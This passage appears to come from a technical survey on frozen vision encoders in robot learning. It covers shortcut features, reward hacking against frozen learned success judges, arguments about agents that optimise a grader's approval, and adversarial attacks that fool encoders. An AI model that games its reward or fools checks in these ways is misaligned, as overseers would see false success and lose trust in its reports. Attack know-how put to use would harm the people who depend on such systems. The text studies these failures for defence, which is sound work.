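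In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained agents to find a particular object, such as a bed or a fridge, in simulated houses. They then changed the appearance of the houses but kept the floor plan, the position of every object and the starting points the same. One agent learned to see from scratch through PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error, guided by a reward.

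This agent reached the goal in 94% of trials in the original house. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced only the goal object with another of the same type, its success rate fell to 58%. New lighting changed the colours about five times as much as the new object did, but the agent still succeeded in 95% of trials. It had apparently learned to recognise one particular bed rather than beds in general. All the agents with frozen encoders still succeeded in at least 82% of trials after the same replacement, so features learned from a large and varied set of pictures gave some protection against this shortcut.

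A frozen encoder can also introduce a shortcut. Suppose the only useful feature for detecting people is z₁ = p + 0.5b, where p is 1 if a person is present and 0 otherwise, and b is the brightness of the corridor. An empty corridor with b = 2 then gives the same z₁ as a dark corridor (b = 0) with a person in it. If another feature contained b by itself, a linear head could use it to subtract the effect of brightness. If none does, even a balanced set of training pictures will not help the head separate the two cases. Fine-tuning could help by changing how the encoder mixes p and b.

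Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) showed in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that a pre-trained model's biases can persist after adaptation to a new task, even if the new training data have been deliberately balanced to remove them. A builder who checks only the pictures used to train the new head can therefore miss a problem that came with the encoder, which is a reason to audit the encoder itself for shortcuts.

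Srivastava and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Two of their frozen encoders, I-JEPA and MAE, have the same architecture and differ only in their pre-training objective. Agents using either one succeeded about 90% of the time in the original houses. After the walls, floors, ceilings, lighting and sky changed, success was 47% with I-JEPA and 35% with MAE, compared with 52% for an agent that learned to see from scratch. In one house, new lighting and sky reduced success with MAE from 92% to 61%, but reduced the from-scratch agent's success only from 91% to 89%. MAE's results in that house varied widely between training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the policy using MAE learned in the same house as the from-scratch agent, so much of its extra sensitivity to light probably came from the encoder.

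### Precise tasks in familiar surroundings

A builder can keep a pre-trained encoder frozen, fine-tune it, or train a network of the same design from random weights. Chen and colleagues compared all three on LIBERO, 40 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, with 50 trials per task. The test scenes resembled the demonstrations, so the comparison measures performance under familiar conditions. Their main encoder was a small version of DINOv2. They also tried ResNet-34, an older type of image network, starting from either ImageNet-trained or random weights.

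They also measured how well a small extra network could predict the demonstrated actions from the 48 vectors. The R² column gives the share of variation in those actions that the network could predict.

| Starting weights | Further training | Success on LIBERO | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | fine-tuned | 97.0% | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 | frozen | 77.2% | 0.24 |
| Random, same design | trained with the policy | 78.1% | 0.59 |
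| ResNet-34 from ImageNet | fine-tuned | 74.5% | 0.73 |
| ResNet-34, random | trained with the policy | 82.1% | 0.54 |

Freezing DINOv2 lowered performance by 19.8 percentage points and removed the whole benefit of pre-training. The frozen version and the version that started from random weights differed by 0.9 points, which is small enough to be due to chance over 2,000 trials. Pre-training did not always help even with fine-tuning, since ResNet-34 did worse with ImageNet weights than with random ones.

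Chen and colleagues conclude that frozen features retain much less of the detail needed for action. The R² of 0.24 fits that explanation but is weaker evidence than it first appears. The extra network received the 48 condensed vectors, not DINOv2's own output, so the condensing network may have lost the detail. R² also tracks success poorly in the rest of the table. DINOv2's design with random initialisation had more than twice the frozen encoder's R² but almost the same success rate, and ResNet-34 had a higher R² with ImageNet weights but completed fewer tasks.

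Chen and colleagues found that all the versions trained with the policy could identify the task perfectly from the first frame. Even so, the ImageNet version of ResNet-34 succeeded in only 37.0% of trials in the group where the goal depends on the instruction. This suggests that its features had lost fine detail, such as the exact position of an object, rather than the general content of the scene.

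The 19.8-point gap may also overstate how much freezing the encoder hurts performance. Chen and colleagues trained each version only once, and another run might give different figures. They also trained every part of the fine-tuned version, including the network that processes the instruction, but their list of the parts trained in the frozen version leaves that network out. If it was frozen too, some of the gap comes from language rather than vision. Some of these tasks depend heavily on language, since removing the instruction reduced success in one group from 95.8% to 9.2%.

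### Familiar tasks in changed surroundings

Srivastava and colleagues tested the opposite case, where the task stays the same but its surroundings look different. They used five simulated houses and trained each type of agent five times in each house, for 300,000 steps per run. The agent received a small colour picture and could move forward, turn, or tilt its camera. It succeeded if the goal was visible and within 1.5 metres of it within 200 steps. Every test used starting positions that the agent had not started from in training.

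Some agents used PPO, and others used TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned world model (a network that predicts the results of actions). The table shows average success first in the original houses, then after changes to surfaces, lighting and sky, and finally after further changes to objects and clutter.

| Learning method and encoder | Original house | New surfaces, lighting and sky | Objects and clutter changed too |
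|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, from scratch | 93% | 52% | 29% |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA | 90% | 47% | 39% |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 92% | 35% | 26% |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 92% | 72% | 66% |
| TD-MPC2, from scratch | 99% | 64% | 54% |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 99% | 88% | 80% |

Freezing DINOv2 made almost no difference in the original houses but more than doubled PPO's success after all the changes. It also helped TD-MPC2. The other two frozen encoders did much worse than DINOv2, although I-JEPA still beat the from-scratch PPO agent in the final column. The benefit therefore depends on which features the frozen encoder provides.

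DINOv2's features remained sensitive to changes in surfaces. When only the walls, floors and ceilings changed, the success rate was 72% with PPO and 89% with TD-MPC2. With the full set of changes in one house, the PPO agent using frozen DINOv2 succeeded 22% of the time, and the TD-MPC2 agent about 50%. An average across houses can hide such a failure. The delivery robot might work well in four repainted buildings and still fail in a fifth.

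Srivastava and colleagues also had no fine-tuned agents, so their results cannot show whether freezing DINOv2 was better than adapting it. DINOv2 was larger than the other two encoders and was trained on a larger set of images. The goal never moved, so an agent could partly memorise the goal's location and use wall textures to work out its own position. Repainting the walls would then remove a landmark as well as change how the house looked.

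Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) did include fine-tuning in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used DreamerV3, a method that trains a policy inside the predictions of a learned world model, and replaced its usual image network with DINOv2 or CLIP. They tested each encoder fully frozen, with only the last quarter of its layers fine-tuned, and with all of its layers fine-tuned. The baseline was DreamerV3's own image network, trained from scratch. They trained each version three times.

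In one task, a simulated arm with a camera on its wrist had to pick up a household object and bring it to a marked place. Under the training conditions, the network trained from scratch scored highest, and the pre-trained encoders scored higher the more they were fine-tuned. New objects and positions reduced scores by only 4.7% on average, and the from-scratch network still scored highest. When Jones and colleagues also replaced the light wooden table with a darker one, the from-scratch network and both fully fine-tuned encoders scored worse than random actions. The frozen and partly fine-tuned encoders kept high scores, with partly fine-tuned DINOv2 showing the smallest drop, 28%.

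The other task was driving on a simulated highway, with training in clear weather and tests in fog, rain or darkness. The network trained from scratch lost 79% of its score in the mild conditions and 87% in the severe ones, while frozen DINOv2 lost 6% and 33%. The fully fine-tuned encoders performed adequately in the mild conditions but very poorly in the severe ones. Pre-training did not make learning measurably faster in either task.

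On the dark table, the failing policies tended to turn the camera away from the table. Jones and colleagues suspect that full fine-tuning had taught the encoder to rely on the table's texture, which would be another shortcut. They also found that fine-tuned encoders had become worse at recognising ImageNet categories. Across the pre-trained versions, ImageNet accuracy correlated with performance under the hardest changes at 0.86 for picking and 0.92 for driving, while performance under training conditions did not predict performance under those changes.

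This appears to contradict Dong and colleagues, who found no useful relation between ImageNet accuracy and policy success. The results probably differ because Dong and colleagues compared encoders with different kinds of pre-training, while Jones and colleagues compared versions of the same two encoders after different amounts of fine-tuning, so a fall in ImageNet accuracy measured how much each had forgotten. A builder could use ImageNet accuracy to detect damage from fine-tuning, but not to choose between DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

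### Freezing part of the system

Jones and colleagues' intermediate option, fine-tuning only the last quarter of the layers, gave the best results under the hardest changes in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, DINOv2 on the driving task, the fully frozen encoder did better. Partial fine-tuning seems to let an encoder adapt to the task while keeping much of its original stability, but two tasks and three runs per version are too few to establish what proportion of the layers to fine-tune.

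Grover and colleagues tested their pairing of one frozen and one trained encoder in OpenVLA. On four simulated manipulation tasks, with 300 trials each, this change alone raised average success from 35.0% to 55.6%. The test scenes closely matched the training images, so the pairing helped even when the surroundings had not changed.

Most of that gain disappeared once Grover and colleagues changed how the model represents actions and trained it on general questions about pictures alongside the robot data. These two changes alone brought success to 78.2%, and adding the frozen encoder raised it only to 78.5%. The frozen encoder helped more under new backgrounds, lighting, textures and camera positions, where success rose from 73.1% to 76.6%, and with unfamiliar wording in a can-picking task, where it rose from 62.5% to 84.5%. The gain from freezing therefore depends on what else protects the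 pre-trained features, and the extra training data may already have done much to protect them.

*SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) kept all the image networks frozen but changed what the policy receives from them. A frozen detector finds objects that match a short list of words, such as "robot", "cube" and "background", and a frozen segmentation network outlines them. The system averages the patch features within each outline to produce one vector per object, and a trained policy uses these vectors to choose actions. In tests on eight manipulation tasks with 12 kinds of visual change, Brown and Berseth report improvements over earlier methods of 15% under easy changes and 88% under the hardest.

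Describing a scene as separate objects makes it easier for a policy to ignore a new wall colour, but it also adds a step where information can be lost. If the delivery robot used this method and its list contained "parcel" and "door" but not "person", a bystander might contribute only a small part of the background average. The data-processing inequality applies to object vectors as well as encoder features, so a policy that receives only these vectors could not recover the missing detail.

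### How far the results agree

A useful encoder should give clearly different features to scenes that need different actions, and similar features to scenes that need the same action. These requirements conflict because keeping features stable discards information. If the features stay exactly the same when a wall changes from white to green, no head can use them to determine the wall's colour. This stability helps a robot that only needs to get past the wall, but a robot that has to follow green signs would fail. Someone who trains a general encoder cannot know which details a later task will need.

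This explains much of the apparent disagreement. Chen and colleagues measured precise actions in scenes like those in training, where small differences in position matter and stable features bring no benefit. Srivastava and colleagues measured navigation in houses whose appearance changed, where the agent needed little fine detail. They averaged DINOv2's patch features into a single list, which loses much of the layout, yet the agent still reached 92% in the original houses. In both experiments, frozen DINOv2 did about as well as a network trained from scratch when conditions matched training. Its advantage appeared only when the surroundings changed, which Chen and colleagues did not test with a frozen encoder.

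Fine detail cannot explain all of these results, however. Huang and colleagues' small policies achieved 81.7% success on manipulation tasks with frozen DINOv3 and 85.5% with frozen C-RADIOv4. These percentages are not directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' because the tasks and encoders differ, but they show that frozen features can be good enough for some manipulation. The failure of frozen I-JEPA and MAE also shows that an encoder can be sensitive to changes in appearance without fine-tuning.

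Findings on world models conflict more directly. According to Jones and colleagues, earlier experiments by Schneider and colleagues found that frozen encoders, including DINOv2, generalised worse than networks trained from scratch when used with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Jones and colleagues attribute this to the use of mild changes of a kind the agents had already met in training, and they got the same result with mild changes of their own. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the less realistic pictures in the earlier experiments and the single linear layer connecting the encoder to the rest of the system could also explain the result. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

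The effect of full fine-tuning is also unresolved. It was clearly the best option in Chen and colleagues' tests but among the worst when Jones and colleagues changed the table. Both results could be correct. If so, a builder who selects a system by its success in familiar scenes will tend to choose the one most likely to fail when surfaces are repainted. Repeating Chen and colleagues' comparison in scenes with new textures and lighting would test this directly.

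The delivery robot's distance head depends on fine spatial detail, and its "person present" guard has to keep working after the building gets new carpets. The builder could fine-tune one copy of the encoder for distance and leave another frozen for the guard. That would roughly double the computation for vision and require separate tests for each copy. Because both copies started with the same weights, they could still miss the same person.

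## When a frozen classifier decides whether the goal has been reached

The delivery robot's training reinforces any behaviour that the learned "parcel delivered" head classifies as a delivery. The robot can therefore be rewarded without delivering anything, even if the head has a low error rate on ordinary pictures.

### How a rare error becomes the usual result

Suppose the head outputs "yes" for 95% of completed deliveries and for 2% of failed ones. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the probability that an approved attempt is a real delivery is

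P(delivered | "yes") = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p))

An approval is right 97.9% of the time when half the attempts succeed. But a policy that has just begun to learn may succeed only 1% of the time. In 10,000 attempts, the head then approves 95 of the 100 real deliveries and 198 of the 9,900 failures, so an approval is right only 32% of the time, even though neither the head nor its error rates have changed.

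A learner also makes many attempts. If the classifier wrongly approves 2% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false approval in 100 failed attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Real errors are not independent, because failures that look alike tend to get the same output. The classifier might reject a hundred similar failures, but once the robot finds a failure that the classifier approves, it can probably repeat it.

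Repeatable errors are much more harmful than random ones. Suppose the builder keeps only the approved attempts, trains a new policy to imitate them, and repeats this several times. After the first round, 32% of attempts are real deliveries. If the head's errors were random, the second round would raise this to 96% and the third to 99.9%, because a failed attempt would rarely pass twice. But a frozen head gives the same output for the same picture. If the false approvals come from one kind of picture and the new policy reproduces it, those attempts pass every time, and further rounds leave the success rate at 32%.

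Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that delivers no parcels, even while the builder's chart shows a perfect score. Suppose the head accepts any picture with a parcel in the lower half and a door in the upper half. That describes a real delivery, but also a parcel still on the robot's tray when the robot faces the nearest door. A policy that always drives to the nearest door and stops earns 1 point per attempt. A policy that delivers every parcel earns 0.95 on average, unless it also learns to avoid the deliveries that the head misses. Stopping at the nearest door also earns the reward sooner, and with a discount of γ = 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for only 37% as much. Training therefore favours stopping at the nearest door over delivering parcels.

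This is usually called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), distinguishes what developers want from the reward they actually use. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a system towards behaviour that earns a high reward but is worse by the developers' real standard. The reward and the quality of the behaviour often rise together at first. Strong optimisation then pushes the system towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, where the reward is least reliable.

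Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), using a separate "gold" model in place of human raters. As they optimised harder against a learned reward, the gold model's score first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. *CriticHack* (2026) examines the same problem for visual rewards in robotics.

### A robot that never fitted the nut

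Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm using a frozen vision-language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, to judge success. The model received a few frames from the attempt and a description of the task, and output 1 for success or 0 for failure. In their main illustration, the arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The arm started with a policy that imitated demonstrations, then continued learning with the model's output as the reward at every step. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose but the arm never completed the task.

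The judge was already poor at this task before training began. Gumbsch and colleagues cut successful demonstrations into clips that stopped at different moments. With its original instruction, the judge approved 5.3% of the unfinished nut clips and 0.6% of the finished ones. A policy that fitted the nut every time would have earned almost no reward. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn to get false approvals, but it doesn't show an accurate judge failing under optimisation.

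Their remedy keeps the judge's weights frozen and changes its instruction. A second vision-language model proposes new wording based on a demonstration and some of the judge's mistakes. The program keeps the new wording if it improves the share of unfinished clips rejected plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips approved. Because finished clips count for so little, the search mainly aims to avoid false approvals, but it can easily get stuck on a judge that rejects everything. The researchers therefore ran the search ten times and chose the best result.

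| Task | Finished clips approved, before | Finished clips approved, after | Unfinished clips approved, before | Unfinished clips approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 100% | 68.8% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Nut onto peg | 0.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Pull box with stick | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Square nut onto square peg | 33.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column come from the same expert demonstrations that the program used to choose the wording, and these probably contain few of the odd failures that a learning robot produces. Policies trained with the new instructions provide better evidence. They succeeded more often, by up to 40% on some simulated tasks. When a real arm had to put a lid on a pot, the new instruction worked about as well as a reward that the researchers had defined by hand. That reward was also a stand-in for success, because it checked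 whether the arm's hand was within a few centimetres of a target position and did not check the lid directly.

Some of the new instructions rely on surprising cues. Two alternative versions for closing a box require the robot to have lifted the box off the table, and the main version for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a visible green dot. Such cues can coincide with success in a few demonstrations but not elsewhere. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that the wording could overfit if the scene later looks different.

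Other judges for robots make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that in tests, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 when a robot was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and 2 out of 5 when a robot had successfully opened a drawer. RoboReward's own judge often gave full marks in cluttered scenes when the robot handled the wrong object, according to *Robometer* (2026).

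*SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the success a judge reports with the success the robot achieves. General models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as judges mainly because the robot found behaviour that raised their scores without solving the task. SOLE-R1's own judge, trained specifically for this role, more often gave rewards too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. A weak reward is the safer failure because the builder can see that the robot's score is low, whereas reward hacking produces a good score that hides the failure.

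### How the design of the reward changes the result

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled study of vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion weights. The models had to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. Each model first learned from example answers, which gave a baseline, and was then trained further against one of several rewards. A model with 235 billion weights evaluated the results. Most of the rewards were written rules, so the study mainly concerns imperfect rewards in general rather than frozen learned judges.

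The simplest reward scored only whether the model answered or refused. Refusing a risky question earned +3 and answering it earned −3, while answering a harmless question earned +1.5 and refusing it earned −1.5. If a model estimates that a question is risky with probability p, refusing earns more on average when 6p > 3(1 − p), or p > 1/3. The reward therefore favours refusing many questions that are probably harmless.

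A better reward also gave credit for words that matched a reference answer. A third version added credit for naming items on a list of the picture's contents and a penalty for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. The table shows what share of responses to clearly harmless or clearly risky questions the evaluator classified as reward hacking.

| Model size | Answer or refusal only | Reference answer added | Keyword check of the picture also added |
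|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but they still did it. With the simplest reward, the largest model gave a worse response than its baseline in 54.9% of comparisons. With the reference answer added, its responses improved on average, but 26.4% still got worse. Ambiguous questions increased reward hacking, for example from 42.6% to 48.1% for the smallest model with the simplest reward.

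The keyword check made matters worse at every size, because a response can name objects in the picture without using them to answer the question. Yao and colleagues then used a vision-language model to judge whether responses drew on the picture, this time for questions about charts, and reward hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual checks help only when they are reliable. That is plausible, but the comparison changed both the task and the type of check. The same model also judged responses during training and served as the study's evaluator, so some of the improvement could reflect responses that suit that model.

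Yao and colleagues also looked separately at responses that scored higher on the reward than the baseline's response to the same question. In several settings, reward hacking was more common among these responses than overall. This does not prove that training caused each failure, since the baseline's response might have been bad too.

The learning method also affected how often models hacked the reward. In a stress test, one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points and most other responses lost a point. Models trained with RLOO hacked the reward in 67% to 68% of responses, compared with 48% to 53% for GRPO. In the smallest model, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, so a more efficient learning method is not always an advantage when the reward is wrong.

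### Does a system always exploit its judge?

Many plans for making AI safe use a "helper" model to train or check a main system. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that any current helper has inputs on which it fails badly, and that training a main system to raise the helper's score pushes that system toward finding them. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because an ordinary training algorithm can search for those inputs.

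The evidence includes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version in 97% of games. Despite its strong average performance, KataGo still had a weakness that could be found with far less computation. Go is an imperfect comparison for a robot, because the attacking program could try any legal move, whereas the delivery robot can't set the pixels of its camera picture individually. It can change the picture only by choosing where to drive, where to point the camera and what to do with the parcel.

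How much a robot can exploit a good judge therefore depends on whether its actions can produce the pictures that the judge gets wrong. Gumbsch and colleagues showed that ordinary robot movements were enough to exploit a poor judge. None of the robot experiments above tests a judge as accurate as the parcel head over long training, so the argument supports caution more strongly than it supports a prediction for every system.

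FAR.AI rates the risk as high when a helper's output is the reward, and as low to medium when the main system learns by imitation. If the delivery robot learned only by copying human-driven deliveries, and the head only counted completed ones, false approvals would make the count wrong but would not affect the policy. However, learning by imitation limits a system to roughly human performance.

A single check after training also gives the system no reward for passing. But a developer who has spent a lot on a system will probably adjust it after a failed check and try again. Repeated attempts can select a bad version that the check wrongly passes, even if the system was never rewarded for passing. If the check wrongly passes 2% of bad versions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 bad versions passes is 33%.

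### Agents that aim at a high grade

A separate argument concerns the finished agent's aim. Suppose one part of an agent proposes plans, another part grades them, and the agent aims to find the plan with the highest grade. A plan that exploits an error in the grader can then fully achieve that aim. A more accurate grader makes such plans harder to find but does not change the aim. According to this argument, developers should avoid this design altogether, because it makes one part of the agent search for mistakes that another part has to avoid making.

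The argument does not apply to everything trained with a reward. Reward changes a policy during training, but the finished policy need not calculate or pursue it. The delivery policy might simply learn to find the right door and put the parcel down, and it would then keep doing so even if the builder removed the head. The planner in DINO-WM is much closer to the design that the argument criticises, because it searches for action sequences that score well every time it plans, even after training.

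Suppose the robot could stop in front of a poster that shows a parcel by a door. An agent that aims for a "yes" from the head would rate this plan highly. An agent that aims for deliveries could predict that nobody would receive a parcel and reject the plan, even if it knew the head would output "yes". This second agent's idea of a delivery might contain errors, but it would have no reason to look for them, and most of its plans would start from methods that had worked before.

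But this idea of a delivery is also learned. If it wrongly counts leaving an empty box at the door, a capable planner might find that option just by searching for efficient deliveries. This is more likely in a new building, which may allow false deliveries that nobody could correct because they never came up during training.

The disagreement is largely about how widely an agent searches. If one plan in a million exploits an error in the classifier, an agent that considers ten independent plans has a 0.001% chance of finding such a plan, while an agent that considers ten million is almost certain to find one. Searching narrowly gives some protection, but it also makes the agent less able to find good new solutions. The arguments on this point are still mostly based on thought experiments.

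### Building an agent from inspected modules

Another proposal is to build agents from standard modules that rarely change, such as modules for vision, spatial reasoning and memory. Manufacturers might build them into chips. If replacing a module cost far more than reusing it, many developers would keep the same ones for years, which would give researchers time to inspect them. Researchers would then have to check only the trained part that connects the modules in each new agent.

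Builders already reuse a few popular encoders, so part of the proposal is already in place. But inspection has not kept up, and the training data for SigLIP and DINOv2 are not public. The proposal also faces two objections that better inspection would not resolve.

The first is that the trained part may ignore a module or learn its own replacement. Keeping the trained part small does not rule out a hidden shortcut. Supporters reasonably answer that a small connecting network is unlikely to contain a hidden vision system better than the best one available, but a harmful replacement can be much simpler than a complete vision system. The false approval at the nearest door depends only on a parcel low in the picture and a door above it, and a small network could easily learn to detect both from patch features.

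The connections between the parts give a firmer guarantee. If pictures reach the policy only through the frozen encoder, the policy cannot recover anything the encoder discarded, by the data-processing inequality. But it can still ignore the "person present" head and calculate something else from the same features. To prevent that, the builder would have to give the policy only the heads' outputs, and a distance and two yes-or-no answers are probably too little information to steer a robot along a corridor.

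The second objection is that learned concepts come without labels. A variant of the proposal would keep a learned model of the world separate from the policy, simulate the policy's plans in that model, and reject dangerous ones before the agent acts. To recognize a dangerous plan, someone would first have to know which combinations of features mean that a person gets hurt. People could not read millions of unlabelled features for every plan, especially if the agent makes several plans a second.

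A trained head could supply the missing label, but it would be another learned evaluator, and an agent that kept proposing plans until one passed would again be searching for the head's errors. Freezing does make labels more useful, because once researchers establish what a feature means, that meaning stays valid as long as the weights and input preprocessing don't change. But a frozen module cannot learn new concepts. Any new concepts the agent needs have to develop in the trained part, which nobody has inspected in advance.

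### Limiting how hard the system optimises

A common way to limit reward hacking is to penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting point. Wang and colleagues give the standard form, which maximises

E[r] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting policy, D_KL measures how far the new policy π differs from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy could choose freely among whole attempts a, the best solution would be

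π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

Approved real deliveries and false approvals both have r = 1, so the formula makes both more common by the same factor, and the penalty does not favour the real ones. With β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, about 148. If the starting policy succeeds 1% of the time, the trained policy gets approval for 82% of its attempts but delivers only 27% of parcels. If the starting policy succeeds half the time, the trained policy delivers 97%.

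This is a strong reason to start with a policy that already works, such as one learned from demonstrations. That helps only if most of the judge's approvals go to successful attempts. Gumbsch and colleagues started from an imitation policy, but their judge approved unfinished nut clips more often than finished ones.

A builder can also set a higher confidence threshold for giving a reward. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language judge approved too many failed attempts when asked for a plain yes or no. Accepting an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false approvals. A stricter threshold leaves fewer errors for the learner to find, but it can still search for images that score above the threshold.

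Freezing the classifier has mixed effects on these limits. It makes training runs comparable, so the builder can measure real deliveries separately and stop training when they begin to fall. But the classifier's errors also stay the same, so the learner can keep exploiting any error it finds until the builder intervenes.

### Using several judges

Suppose two classifiers have the parcel head's error rates and make independent mistakes, and the robot gets a reward only if both approve. Together they approve 0.04% of failures and about 90% of deliveries. If the policy succeeds in 1% of attempts, 96% of joint approvals are correct, compared with 32% of approvals from one classifier.

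It is hard to get independent errors from classifiers built on frozen encoders. If the second classifier approves half of the failures that the first wrongly approves, both approve about 1% of failures. The goal has then been reached in only 48% of the cases they both approve. Two heads on the delivery robot's encoder might do no better. Different encoders should help more, although they can also fail on the same inputs.

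Even when two judges are independent, a long search can find a failed attempt that both approve. The chance of this is 98% over 10,000 independent failed attempts. Yao and colleagues cite work on image generators by Hong and colleagues, who found that combining several rewards only partly reduced reward hacking.

### Retraining the judge

The builder could collect pictures of the parcel on the robot's tray, label them as failures, and retrain the "parcel delivered" head. This works if the encoder produces clearly different features for a parcel on the tray and a parcel on the floor. If the features are almost the same, the new head will also reject many real deliveries.

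The builder would then need to change the encoder or give the judge a separate one. Fine-tuning the shared encoder would also change the inputs to the distance head and the "person present" guard, so fixing the reward could make the robot worse at detecting people.

Retraining also needs reliable human labels. FAR.AI notes that people can correct a judge during training if they recognise the failure in time, but the main system may find the judge's errors faster than people can label them. People also make mistakes, as in one known case where training produced a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Wang and colleagues add that a judge and a policy that keep adapting to each other can develop shared blind spots instead of removing them.

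A practical compromise is to retrain the classifier in rounds. The builder freezes one version while the policy learns, has people review a sample of the attempts that version classified as successful, then retrains and retests the classifier before the next round. Each set of test results applies to a specific version, although the policy can still exploit that version until the round ends.

### Checking the physical result

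The most useful second check measures something the encoder does not process. For example, a weight sensor in the robot's tray would immediately expose the false approvals at the nearest door, because it would detect that the parcel was still in the tray. A misleading camera image can't change the sensor's reading.

The weight sensor detects only that the parcel has gone. Dropping it outside the wrong office would satisfy both the sensor and a camera head that accepts any parcel near any door. Checking the robot's recorded position would catch that mistake, and a scan by the recipient would be better still because it confirms the result the builder wants. Each extra check removes some false successes, but the learner can still search for behaviour that passes all of them.

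A recipient's scan may be too slow or expensive to use as the reward for every attempt, but the builder can still request scans for a random sample of approved deliveries and keep the results out of training. If all of the policy's approvals are now false, the first few scans will almost certainly reveal it. If only 10% are false, five random scans have a 41% chance of finding at least one, so the builder needs to keep checking after training appears to have succeeded.

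## Hostile images and hidden backdoors

Someone who wants the robot to fail can search for the encoder's errors much more directly than a policy in training, which can exploit only the errors that its own driving brings into the camera's view. The attacker can alter the picture so that the encoder misreads it, or hide a behaviour in the encoder before the builder downloads the file.

### What the attacker knows and can change

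A white-box attacker has the module's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects its output. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and has to probe the module from outside, or prepare the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the real one. Anyone can be a white-box attacker against a public frozen encoder, because the robot uses the same weights that are published online.

A digital attack alters the stored colour values of a picture. Researchers usually limit the change to each value to a maximum, ε. The values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps, which people rarely notice. A physical attack alters the scene, for example with a printed patch. The patch can be plainly visible, but it has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Many robot studies test patches only in simulation, where the program inserts them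 into the simulated camera's view.

An attacker who can edit the delivery robot's camera stream has already broken into its computer and probably has easier ways to cause a crash, so a poster on the corridor wall is the more realistic threat. Digital attacks matter more for systems that accept images from strangers.

Small changes to an image can have large effects because there are so many pixels. If gᵢ is the effect of colour value i on a head's score, small changes δᵢ alter the score by about Σ gᵢδᵢ. Random changes mostly cancel, so their total effect grows only with the square root of the number of values. An attacker who knows the gᵢ can choose the sign of each change so that the effects add up. With 150,000 values of equal influence, the attacker's change alters the score almost 390 times as much as a typical random change of the same size. Real encoders are not linear, so this is only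 a rough guide, but it explains how a module can tolerate ordinary noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

### One altered picture, several failed tasks

An attack on a particular head needs that head's weights, but a task-agnostic attack uses only the encoder. The attacker looks for a picture x′ within the budget that makes f(x′) as different as possible from f(x). Every head on the encoder then receives f(x′).

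Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested task-agnostic attacks on 18 encoders, including versions of DINOv2, MAE and I-JEPA. In one experiment they froze the small version of DINOv2 and trained one head to classify pictures and another to outline the objects in them. They limited the average squared change to the pixel values, so a typical change was about 2.5 steps out of 255. The outline score measures overlap with the correct outlines, with 100 as a perfect score.

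| Change to the picture | Classification accuracy | Outline score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 95.8% | 81.2 |
| Blur | 94.5% | 80.3 |
| Attack on the classification head | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Attack on the outlining head | 40.6% | 9.2 |
| Task-agnostic attack on the patch features | 0.1% | 11.6 |

The attack that did not use either head damaged each task nearly as much as the attack designed for that task. A builder who tested the system only on compressed and blurred images would have concluded that it was very reliable.

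The same approach damaged larger systems. PaliGemma is a vision-language model that uses SigLIP as its encoder. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked SigLIP alone, without running the much larger language model, PaliGemma's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 38.7% on counting questions. It fell less on yes-or-no questions, from 95.9% to 76.0%, perhaps because the language model can often guess the answers. The approach also cut CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a version of ImageNet from 56% to 0.03%.

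Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, got similar results with a different method, which also disturbs how a vision transformer combines information from different patches. With ε = 8/255, BLIP-2's caption score fell from 1.29 to 0.07. With the small DINOv2, the outline score on another dataset fell from 0.42 to 0.008, and the typical depth error rose from 0.49 to 1.46. An attack designed for the depth head raised the depth error further, to 2.60, so knowing the task still helps an attacker.

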